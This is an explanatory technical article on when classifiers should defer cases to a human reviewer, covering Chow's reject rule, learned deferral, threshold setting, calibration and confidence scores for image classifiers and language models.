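# Deferring to a human reviewer on model confidence alone

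## Two ways to decide which cases a human should take

Confidence-only deferral is a rule for dividing decisions between a person and a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories. With each answer, the classifier outputs a confidence score, which should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. If the score falls below a set threshold, a human reviewer decides the case instead. The rule doesn't consider which cases the reviewer tends to get right. Learned deferral, the main alternative, uses records of the reviewer's past decisions to predict where the reviewer will do better than the model, and passes on those cases.

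Deferring on model confidence alone is easy to implement, and a hospital or a court can do it before collecting any of the reviewer's decisions. Whether it works well enough depends on how often the human and the model make errors on the same cases.

### A radiologist behind the classifier

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a standard example, diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. A classifier either answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or leaves the image to a radiologist, whose answer then stands. The radiologist may have information the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, but may still be wrong. Counting the errors of either one requires a reference answer, which could come from a consensus of three or more other radiologists. Mozannar and colleagues prefer dividing the cases this way to the more familiar arrangement,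 in which the model offers a second opinion, because earlier studies found that people rely too heavily on a model's advice when it is wrong.

The amount of work at stake is large. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial, in which the output did not affect care, of a commercial model on 63,083 chest X-rays from five British hospital sites. The model called 12,422 films normal, about 20%, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among them, or roughly one in 400. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) gives a similar share from a hospital study by Plesner, in which a model could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays by itself. A full account of the shared system also needs the radiologists' error rate on the other 80%, which neither figure measures.

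Rejection is when a classifier declines to answer, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Deferral is rejection in which the case goes to a reviewer, who decides it and may get it wrong. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the reviewer, and coverage is the share that the classifier keeps. In the British trial, if a hospital accepted the model's "normal" results and sent every other case to radiologists, coverage would be 20% and the deferral rate 80%. System accuracy is the share of all cases that get the right answer, whether the classifier or the reviewer gave it.

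Accuracy on the covered cases is easy to mistake for system accuracy, which also includes the reviewer's decisions on the withheld cases. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), one of two classifiers of brain tumour scans got 96.2% of all test scans right. Withholding the 5% with the highest entropy (a measure of uncertainty that peaks when a model spreads its probability evenly over the categories) raised its accuracy on the remaining 95% to 98.0%. That figure excludes the withheld scans, so it doesn't depend on how well the reviewer does. The classifier's errors amount to 3.8% of all scans. Errors on covered scans account for 1.9 points of that, which leaves 1.9 points among the withheld scans, where the classifier would have been right only about 62% of the time. If a reviewer gets 90% of the withheld scans right, system accuracy is about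 97.6%. If the reviewer gets only half of them right, it is 95.6%, which is lower than the 96.2% the classifier achieves without a reviewer.

A deferral rule must also specify what counts as a case. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* in which a network judged each of four possible findings on a film separately and withheld any finding whose entropy was too high. When the network kept 70% of findings (a coverage of 0.70), balanced accuracy on those findings (the average of the accuracy on films with the finding and on films without it) rose by 0.07 to 0.09. Radiologists would then have to read the other 30% of findings, which could be spread over anything from about 30% of the films to nearly all of them, depending on how much the uncertain findings cluster on the same films. The problem is worse when a model labels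 an image pixel by pixel. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes that deferring single pixels produces fragmented maps that a human may find impractical to review.

### What each objective charges

Confidence-only and learned deferral descend from two different objectives, that is, two different quantities for a designer to minimise. Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer on case $x$, $m$ for the reviewer's answer and $y$ for the correct one. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the classifier keeps it. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. The rejection objective is

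$$L_{\text{reject}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,c\,\big]$$

and the deferral objective is

$$L_{\text{defer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,(\mathbb{1}[m\neq y] + c)\,\big].$$

Rejection and deferral both assign a penalty of one to each mistake on a case that the classifier keeps. For each case it passes on, rejection assigns a fixed penalty $c$. Deferral instead assigns a penalty of one if the reviewer is wrong, plus a penalty $c$ for the reviewer's time, which may be zero. If $c$ is 0.05, one review counts as much as a twentieth of a mistake.

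Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) point out in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that removing the term for the reviewer's mistake, $\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]$, turns the deferral objective into the rejection objective. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) obtain the same objective in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by setting the whole penalty for consulting the expert to a constant.

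The rejection objective can omit the reviewer's loss without assuming that the reviewer is perfect. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove that it is equivalent to the objective that includes this loss whenever the loss is the same on every case, because a constant loss can be added to the fixed penalty for deferring. For example, if a radiologist is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of film, and the penalty for using their time is 0.05 per film, the total penalty in the rejection objective is 0.15. A fixed penalty can therefore account for the reviewer's average error, but not for how that error varies from case to case.

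Suppose a calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.60 on each of two films, so it is wrong on 40% of films like these. The radiologist is wrong on 5% of films like film A and 45% of films like film B, and review is free. If the rejection objective uses the radiologist's average error of 25% as the penalty for passing on a film, it passes on both, since 40% is more than 25%. The expected number of mistakes is then 0.05 plus 0.45, or 0.50. The deferral objective passes on film A and keeps film B, which lowers the expected number to 0.05 plus 0.40, or 0.45. Madras and colleagues give a medical example like film B, in which a model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment but the doctor is even worse. The model should then answer despite its low confidence.

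The saving in this example is small and depends on the radiologist's error rate. If the radiologist had been wrong on 30% of films like B, both films would have gone to the radiologist under either objective, and a detailed model of the radiologist would not have changed either decision.

### Where knowledge of the reviewer can enter

A system that defers has a classifier, an order in which cases go to the reviewer, and a cutoff in that order where deferral stops. Designers can use information about the reviewer to set any of these three, and much of the difference between methods is in which ones they set this way.

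A system can take the reviewer's strengths into account while the classifier is still in training. Mozannar and Sontag construct a small example with two groups of cases, a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary, and a reviewer who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained without regard to the reviewer is fitted to keep its average error low over both groups, and will probably separate neither. If the reviewer takes the larger group, the classifier can use its boundary to get the smaller group right. The example depends on a classifier too simple for the whole task, and Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains where data or model capacity is limited. Mozannar and colleagues warn, however, that a classifier fitted around a reviewer may have a high error rate on the cases it hands over.

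A designer can change how cases are ranked for review without changing the classifier. Confidence-only deferral ranks cases by the model's confidence, so two films with the same confidence always get the same rank. Madras and colleagues describe a scheme for a yes-or-no classifier in which the model gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and cases that score between a lower and an upper threshold go to the reviewer. Their alternative rule uses the case itself as well as the score, so it can treat film A and film B differently.

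The method of Raghu and colleagues (2019), which Mozannar and Sontag discuss, falls between the two approaches. It trains the classifier without regard to the reviewer, estimates separately how likely the reviewer is to be right on each case, and lets the more reliable of the two decide. Mozannar and Sontag call this the "confidence score method", although it models the reviewer case by case and is therefore a form of learned deferral. The later benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues uses the name "selective prediction" for the confidence-only rule. Like Raghu and colleagues, Soen and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and learn only the deferral rule, which makes theirs a post-hoc rule. They do this because retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive.

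Setting the threshold usually requires some information about the reviewer, even in a confidence-only system. If the radiologists have time for 30% of films, a hospital can use that staffing figure alone to set the threshold so that 30% fall below it. But that doesn't mean the hospital should defer 30%. In the brain scan example, deferring the least certain 5% helps only if the reviewer gets more than about 62% of those scans right, and studying the classifier can't establish whether that is true. When Madras and colleagues fitted thresholds to a finished model, they drew 1,000 random combinations and kept the one with the lowest loss, which for deferral includes the reviewer's mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) reports plenty of theory on when to defer but a continuing need for operational guidance on where to set the thresholds.

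A confidence-only rule ranks cases by the model's confidence alone, but its threshold can still reflect the reviewer's average performance. If an experiment tunes learned deferral on a reviewer's records but sets the simple rule's threshold arbitrarily, the comparison is unfair, because a better threshold might have produced the gains attributed to case-by-case modelling.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

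The idea of letting a classifier decline to decide goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper derived the best possible rule both for a fixed penalty per rejection and for a cap on the share of rejected cases. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises, and many accounts date the field from that paper. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the version without a penalty in 2010, calling it selective classification, and in 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to add a rejection threshold to a trained deep network. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that the best strategy has the same form whether one sets a penalty, a target error or a target coverage.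 In each version, the classifier should keep the cases where its expected loss is low and reject the others. None of these versions includes a reviewer whose accuracy varies from case to case.

Madras and colleagues included the human decision-maker in the model's training and named the approach "learning to defer". They criticised rejection as "inherently nonadaptive" because the model and the decision-maker each act without regard to the other. For example, suppose a judge receives risk scores in bail cases. If the model is unsure about some group of defendants, and the judge is very inaccurate or biased on that same group, handing those cases to the judge makes matters worse. Mozannar and Sontag extended the work from two categories to many, with a training loss that leads to the best division of cases between model and expert, given enough data and a flexible enough model. They also objected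 to relying on confidence, because a classifier trained separately cannot adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses.

These are good reasons to think that confidence can fail, but they do not show how often it does. The first experiments could not show this either, because Madras and colleagues had trouble getting records of real decisions and used other classifiers with some extra information in place of human reviewers.

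Deferring on model confidence alone may also work well for some kinds of uncertainty and badly for others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An X-ray may be ambiguous because its features fit two diagnoses about equally well, or novel because the training data held little like it. A single confidence score can be low for both, but a radiologist might do no better than the model on the ambiguous X-ray and find the novel one routine. Under what patterns of human error does ranking cases by the model's confidence alone lose little system accuracy, and when is the loss large enough to justify modelling the reviewer?

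## Chow's rule and the price of rejection

Under Chow's rule, a classifier rejects a case when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is determined by the loss assigned to a rejection. No other policy has a lower average loss, as long as errors and rejections each have a fixed loss and the classifier outputs the true probability of every class. The derivation shows what a designer can change after learning how good the reviewer is.

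### Comparing two costs on one case

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection $d$. (The rejection objective above used $c$ for this price. From here on, $c$ is only the cost of a reviewer's time.) Suppose that on case $x$ the $L$ possible classes have true probabilities $p_1(x), \dots, p_L(x)$, which add up to 1. If the classifier answers with class $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_k(x)$, so that is the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is the most likely class, with an expected cost of

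$$r(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

A rejection costs $d$ whatever the correct class turns out to be. The classifier should therefore reject when $r(x) > d$, which is the same as

$$\max_k p_k(x) < 1 - d.$$

If the two sides are equal, both choices have the same expected loss. The decision on one case doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss every time gives the lowest possible average loss.

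Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, give the example of a doctor who wants a diagnosis only at 80% confidence or higher and will otherwise order more tests. A rejection price of $d = 0.2$ produces this behaviour. Errors in the probabilities do harm only when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, at this price it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the classifier answers either way.

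Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the cost of an error can be set to 1. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) shows that if an error costs $\lambda_E$ and a rejection costs $\lambda_R$, the confidence threshold is $1 - \lambda_R/\lambda_E$. If a misread film costs a hospital £1,000 and a second reading costs £50, the rejection cost $d$ is 0.05, and the classifier should decide only the films on which its confidence is at least 0.95.

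The classifier should never reject an input if the penalty for rejection, $d$, is above $1 - 1/L$, where $L$ is the number of classes. The largest of $L$ probabilities that add up to 1 is at least $1/L$, so the expected loss from answering is at most $1 - 1/L$. Guessing at random is wrong that fraction of the time, so above this limit even a random guess is better than a rejection. The limit is 0.5 for two classes, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for the ten digits. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (Hjort, 1986) gives the same limit for a system that read symbols on maps and could answer "doubt".

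### The error–reject curve

As the threshold rises, the classifier rejects more cases and makes fewer errors. The error–reject curve plots the share of all cases that it answers wrongly against the share that it rejects. Consider 1,000 chest films that a two-class classifier has sorted into four levels of confidence, with every confidence equal to the true probability of being right:

| Confidence | Films | Expected errors if kept | Errors avoided per film rejected |
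|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 36 | 0.45 |

With no rejections, the classifier makes 102 errors. Rejecting the 80 least certain films reduces that to 66, rejecting 200 reduces it to 36, and rejecting 400 reduces it to 6, so the first 80 rejections remove more errors than the last 200.

Chow's 1970 paper made this exact: the slope of the curve at any point is the price $d$ that leads to that point, with a minus sign because errors fall as rejections rise. The proof is easiest to follow in the notation of Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Let $t = 1 - d$ be the threshold and $f(w)$ the density of cases with confidence $w$. For two classes, the rejection rate and the error rate are

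$$R(t) = \int_{1/2}^{t} f(w)\,dw, \qquad E(t) = \int_{t}^{1} (1-w)\,f(w)\,dw.$$

Raising the threshold slightly, by $dt$, adds $f(t)\,dt$ to the rejection rate. The newly rejected cases all had a confidence of about $t$, so a fraction $1-t$ of them would have been errors, and the error rate falls by $(1-t)f(t)\,dt$. Dividing one change by the other gives

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -(1-t) = -d.$$

At a price of 0.20, then, the classifier should go on rejecting until it takes five more rejections to avoid one more error.

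A designer can also use the slope to calculate the error rate without knowing any correct answers. The price above which the classifier stops rejecting a film equals that film's chance of error. At a price of 0.20, the classifier keeps 200 films with a 0.15 chance of error and 600 with a 0.01 chance, which gives 30 plus 6, or 36 expected errors. Combes and Ferrie restate Chow's general formula, which integrates the price over the changes in the rejection rate. In principle, a hospital could estimate its classifier's error rate by counting how many unlabelled films the classifier rejects at each price. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities, and would be too low if the classifier were overconfident.

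### A price, an error limit or a coverage target

Many organisations can't set a price for rejecting a case. Franc and colleagues observe that errors and rejections may be measured in different units, such as missed diagnoses and minutes of a radiologist's time. They compare Chow's fixed price with two formulations that don't need one. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer limits the error rate among the cases the classifier keeps, and looks for the rule that keeps the most cases within that limit. In the bounded-abstention model, the designer sets a minimum coverage, or share of cases kept, and looks for the rule with the lowest error rate among them.

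Franc and colleagues prove that one kind of strategy is optimal for all three formulations. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, keeps the case if that loss is below a threshold $\alpha$, and rejects it if the loss is above. Only $\alpha$ depends on the formulation. The proof relies mainly on swapping cases. Suppose a rule keeps a film with a 25% chance of error and rejects one with a 15% chance. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors, so the original rule can't have been optimal under any of the three. The proof also covers an already trained classifier that doesn't always pick the best answer, provided the ranking uses that classifier's own chance of error on each case.

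The second and third formulations can require a random choice for cases exactly at the threshold. Suppose the hospital in the example wants the classifier to keep 850 of the 1,000 films. The two most confident groups contain 800 films, and the next group has 120 films with identical confidence. No threshold keeps exactly 850, because the total is 800 without that group and 920 with it. The classifier has to keep each of the 120 films with probability 5/12, which adds 50 films on average.

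An error limit leads to the same problem. Suppose the hospital allows an error rate of 5% among kept films. The 800 films with the highest confidence contain 36 errors, a rate of 4.5%. Adding all 120 films from the next group would raise the rate to 7.2%, but adding 20 of them brings it to exactly 5%, with 41 errors in 820 films. The classifier should therefore keep each film in that group with probability 1/6, even though each has a 25% chance of error. The limit applies to the average error rate, so individual films can exceed it. A hospital that instead rejected every film with more than a 5% chance of error would send radiologists 220 films it could have kept under the average limit.

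With a fixed price of rejection, randomisation is unnecessary because a film exactly at the threshold has the same expected loss whether or not it is rejected. It is also unnecessary when confidence varies continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Chow's 1957 solution for a capped rejection rate relied on a condition of this sort. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* extends that solution to arbitrary distributions by adding the random choice. In practice, ties matter mainly for classifiers with coarse scores. For example, a classifier that takes a vote among the 21 most similar training cases can give a class only 22 different vote shares.

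The strategies have the same form, so choosing a coverage implies a judgment about how bad a rejection is compared with an error. A hospital that keeps 80% of the films in the example has set its threshold between 0.75 and 0.85, as it would if a rejection were 15% to 25% as bad as an error. If its managers think sending a film to a radiologist is much less bad than that, they should send more films.

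None of the three formulations limits the error rate on a particular class. If pneumonia is rare, a classifier can have a 5% error rate on the films it keeps and still miss a large share of the pneumonia cases among them. Hjort and Jon Helgeland worked out the best "doubt" region for a designer who sets a separate limit on the error rate for each class.

### What the price means when a human takes the case

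Soen and colleagues write Chow's rule for deferral as a comparison of two expected losses: the classifier should defer when its own loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost $c$ of a review. If the reviewer is wrong with the same probability $e$ on every case, the two penalties simply add up, as explained earlier, and the price is

$$d = e + c.$$

Suppose the radiologist is wrong on 15% of films, and the hospital values the time for one reading at a twentieth of an error. Then $e = 0.15$, $c = 0.05$ and $d = 0.20$, so the classifier should defer every film with a confidence below 0.80. In the example, the radiologist reads the 200 films in the two least confident groups and gets 30 wrong. The classifier gets 36 of the rest wrong, for a total of 66 errors, compared with 102 for the classifier alone. Deferring the 200 films with a confidence of 0.85 as well would take more of the radiologist's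 time without reducing errors, because the radiologist and the classifier would each get 30 of them wrong.

If a better radiologist, wrong on 8% of films, takes over at the same cost per reading, the price of rejection falls to 0.13 and the threshold rises to 0.87. The films with confidence 0.85 should then go to the radiologist too. This gives a total of 38 errors, 6 by the classifier and 32 by the radiologist, compared with 52 if the hospital had left the threshold at 0.80. The extra 200 readings prevent 14 errors and cost as much as 10.

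With either radiologist, the films with confidence 0.55 are deferred first, then those at 0.75, then those at 0.85. The reviewer's error rate $e$ changes the threshold but not the order. This is true only because $e$ is the same for every film, unlike in the earlier example of films A and B.

The upper limit on $d$ applies here too. With two classes, a reviewer is worth consulting only if $e + c$ is below 0.5. With ten classes the limit is 0.9, so even a reviewer who is wrong 40% of the time can help on cases where the classifier is close to guessing.

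A reviewer's mistake can be weighted differently from the classifier's. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferral to $\alpha$ times the reviewer's error plus a fixed cost $\beta$. If the reviewer's error rate is a constant $e$, the price is $d = \alpha e + \beta$. If a hospital gave a radiologist's mistake half the weight of the classifier's, the price of deferring to the first radiologist would fall from 0.20 to 0.125.

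### When the probabilities are only estimates

The main weakness of Chow's rule is that it requires the true class probabilities, and a trained classifier gives only estimates of them. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) compares the cost of decisions with an abstain option for calibrated and uncalibrated classifier scores. The calibrated scores gave a significantly lower cost at a range of prices of rejection.

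Moving the threshold can fix some errors in the confidence estimates. Suppose a classifier reports 0.95 for cases where its true chance of being correct is 0.85, and 0.90 where it is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier would keep both groups, but with a threshold of 0.92 it would correctly send only the second to the reviewer. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it puts cases in the same order as their true chance of error, and show that any such score gives the optimal strategy once the designer adjusts the threshold. If the estimates put cases in the wrong order, moving a single threshold can't fully correct them.

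Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that confidence can rank cases in the wrong order even in a very simple problem. They use two classes with overlapping bell curves, and assume that the probability estimates are good where the classes are well separated, but too high for one class and too low for the other where they overlap. Suppose a classifier overstates the probability of pneumonia by 0.10 on uncertain films, and so understates the probability of a normal film by the same amount. It calls one film pneumonia with confidence 0.84 when the true probability is 0.74, and another normal with confidence 0.76 when the true probability is 0.86. At a rejection price of 0.20, it should reject films whose true probability is below 0.80, which means rejecting the first and keeping the second. No single confidence threshold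 can do that, because the first film has the higher confidence.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. In the example, the classifier would keep a "pneumonia" answer only at 0.90 or above and a "normal" answer only at 0.70 or above, and would decide correctly on both films. Fumera and colleagues report a proof that for any rejection rate there are class thresholds at least as accurate as Chow's single one. This guarantee is modest, since a designer can always set all the class thresholds to the same value. Improving on Chow's rule requires finding better values, which takes cases with known answers. Their search starts with no rejections and repeatedly raises whichever threshold adds the most accuracy per extra rejection, until it reaches a cap on the rejection rate. This search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

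Fumera and colleagues tested a separate rejection threshold for each class on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 5,124 pixels for training, 5,820 for testing and five classes, such as sugar beet and bare soil. For both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network, class thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates of up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in the test set more closely than one can, so part of the advantage might disappear on new images. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also learns a rejection threshold for each class.

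Separate thresholds are also useful because mistakes on different classes are seldom equally serious. In *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) chooses two cutoffs for a yes-or-no classifier and rejects the cases that score between them. The method finds the cutoffs from the true and false positive rates observed at each possible score, so the score doesn't have to be a probability. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this method is no longer equivalent to Chow's rule once the scores are estimates.

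Tortorella tested the method on a neural network that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women. The penalty for a missed case was twice that for a false alarm, correct answers earned a reward, and each rejection carried a penalty of 12.5 units. When the penalty for a missed case was 50 units, rejection was never worthwhile. At 100 units, it was best to reject scores between 0.20 and 0.25, and at 200 units, scores between 0.10 and 0.70, which covered about half of the patients. If the network's scores had been true probabilities, the band at 100 units would have been 0.30 to 0.375, which doesn't overlap with the one Tortorella found. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since only about 77 patients were available for setting the cutoffs.

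Both methods correct errors shared by a whole class, but they still rank cases within a predicted class by the original score. If a classifier is overconfident about pneumonia on films from one scanner but not another, any single threshold for "pneumonia" will be too low for the first scanner or too high for the second.

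## Measuring confidence and choosing the threshold

Designers can compute several confidence scores from a trained model, each used in place of the true probability in Chow's rule. The scores differ in how well they rank cases and in how closely they match the model's actual chance of being right. Which of the two matters more depends on how the designer sets the threshold.

### Scores from a classifier

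The usual score is the highest softmax probability. Softmax, the last step in most neural-network classifiers, converts the network's raw outputs, called logits, into a positive number for each class, and these numbers add up to 1. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this score only to rank cases, so it does not assume that the numbers are true probabilities. Two other scores are computed from the same numbers: entropy, as in the brain scan example, and the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes.

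With two classes, highest probability, margin and entropy all put cases in the same order, since each depends only on the larger probability. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose a network gives three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on film C, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 on film D. A margin rule defers C first because its top two probabilities are closer, while highest probability and entropy both defer D first. If the probabilities are right and all mistakes are equally bad, D is the better one to defer first, because the classifier has a 52% chance of being wrong on D and a 50% chance on C.

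The choice between highest probability and entropy often makes little difference. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared them on a network that made 708 errors on the 10,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. When the network kept its 5,000 most confident answers, 8 of them were wrong with either score. When it kept 9,000, the counts were 283 and 281. Adding the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class made the ordering worse, with 34 errors among the top 5,000. This was a single training run with a simple measure of distance, so a better measure might still help.

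An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. The designer can average their probabilities or treat disagreement among them as a sign of low confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that ensembles of five networks improved the ordering more than any other method they tried on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation and imitates an ensemble by running one network many times while switching off random parts of it. Geifman and El-Yaniv found it no better than highest probability on the CIFAR sets and much worse on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 60% coverage, the error rate on ImageNet was more than 20% with dropout and 10% with highest probability.

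Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the designer takes a sample of fresh labelled cases, looks at the probability the model gave to the correct class in each, and picks a cutoff that 90% of those probabilities reach. On a new case, the set includes every class that reaches the cutoff. A large set is a reason to defer, but size is a coarse score. For images of skin lesions, *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports that most sets had one class and a noticeable share had two. A clinic with time to review only half of the two-class cases would need another score to choose among them. The 90% rate is also an average over all the sets. If 80% of cases get one class, 20% get two, and the two-class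 sets always contain the right answer, the one-class answers are right only 87.5% of the time.

### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a classifier's 1,000 films fall into five groups of 200, and the designer can choose among three scores:

| Group | Share correct | Accurate score | Inflated score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.846 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.846 |
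| 3 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.846 |

The inflated score is too high in every group but still ranks the groups correctly. The constant score gives every film the classifier's average accuracy, 0.846. It is perfectly calibrated, because 84.6% of the predictions made with that confidence are correct, but it can't be used to rank the films.

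If the radiologists have time for 20% of the films, they get group 5 under both the accurate and the inflated scores, and that group contains 80 of the 154 expected errors. Under the constant score they get a random 20%, which contains about 31 errors. Now suppose the hospital counts each deferral as 0.15 of an error, so that it should defer every film with a confidence below 0.85. With the accurate score, it defers groups 4 and 5, and the total loss is 94. With the inflated score it defers nothing and the loss is 154, and with the constant score it defers everything and the loss is 150.

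A monotone rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change which 20% of cases a hospital defers, but it does change which cases fall below a threshold calculated from a price. Rabanser and Papernot likewise point out that calibration methods that adjust scores after training can't improve the accuracy of the kept cases at a given coverage if they preserve the order. Histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, can do harm by creating ties.

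Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides all the logits by the same number, the temperature. With three or more classes, this can change how cases rank by confidence. At a temperature of 0.5, the highest probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51 on film C and from 0.48 to 0.63 on film D, so D now ranks above C. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the ranking about as good as before.

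Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the AUROC is 0.78 for the accurate and inflated scores and 0.5 for the constant score. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. It is zero for the accurate and constant scores and 0.11 for the inflated score. Ranking is more important than calibration for a hospital that defers a fixed share of its films, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call ranking less useful for deployment.

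### Scores from a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The designer can combine these into a score for the whole answer, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes another option, which is to ask the same model whether its answer is correct and use the probability that the next token is "True". Both scores require token probabilities, which most commercial interfaces to leading models don't provide. Without them, the designer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

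Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, compared stated confidence with agreement across ten answers. These are their results on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.391 | 0.127 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.748 | 0.727 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
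| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.316 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.670 | 0.598 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Neither score was better for every model. Across six benchmarks of reasoning, code and image questions, agreement always gave the better ranking for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while stated confidence always did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A designer therefore has to test both on the model in use, with little help from developers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in any of nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The accuracy of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best at 0.103, although it was consistently underconfident, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst at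 0.367.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a score based on the model's record. They find the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, calculate the share it got right, and average that share with a new estimate the model gives after seeing the record. On four reasoning benchmarks, a reviewer who checked the least confident fifth of answers would see 50% of all errors using this score and 45% using stated confidence alone. The gain is modest, and the method requires past answers that have already been graded.

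Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models, changing only the prompt that came before them. With the bare question as the prompt, the average AUROC was 0.568, close to chance. With the prompt that had produced the answers, it was 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The average token-probability score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen with one prompt would not work with the other.

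Stated confidence can fail at strict thresholds. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models on detecting unsafe or made-up content while allowing only 1% false alarms. On several datasets, stated confidence detected nothing, while scores from token probabilities did better. This is probably because models tend to state a few round numbers, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a finer score, which weights each of ten confidence levels by the probability the model gives it. Extra training on calibration raised this score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question.

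### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases a classifier keeps against the share it keeps, called coverage. Chow's error–reject curve instead counts errors as a share of all cases. With the accurate score in the five-group example, the error rate among kept films is 2% at 20% coverage, 5.7% at 60% and 15.4% at full coverage. With the constant score, it is 15.4% at every coverage. To compare scores without choosing a coverage, researchers often average this error rate over all coverages, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better.

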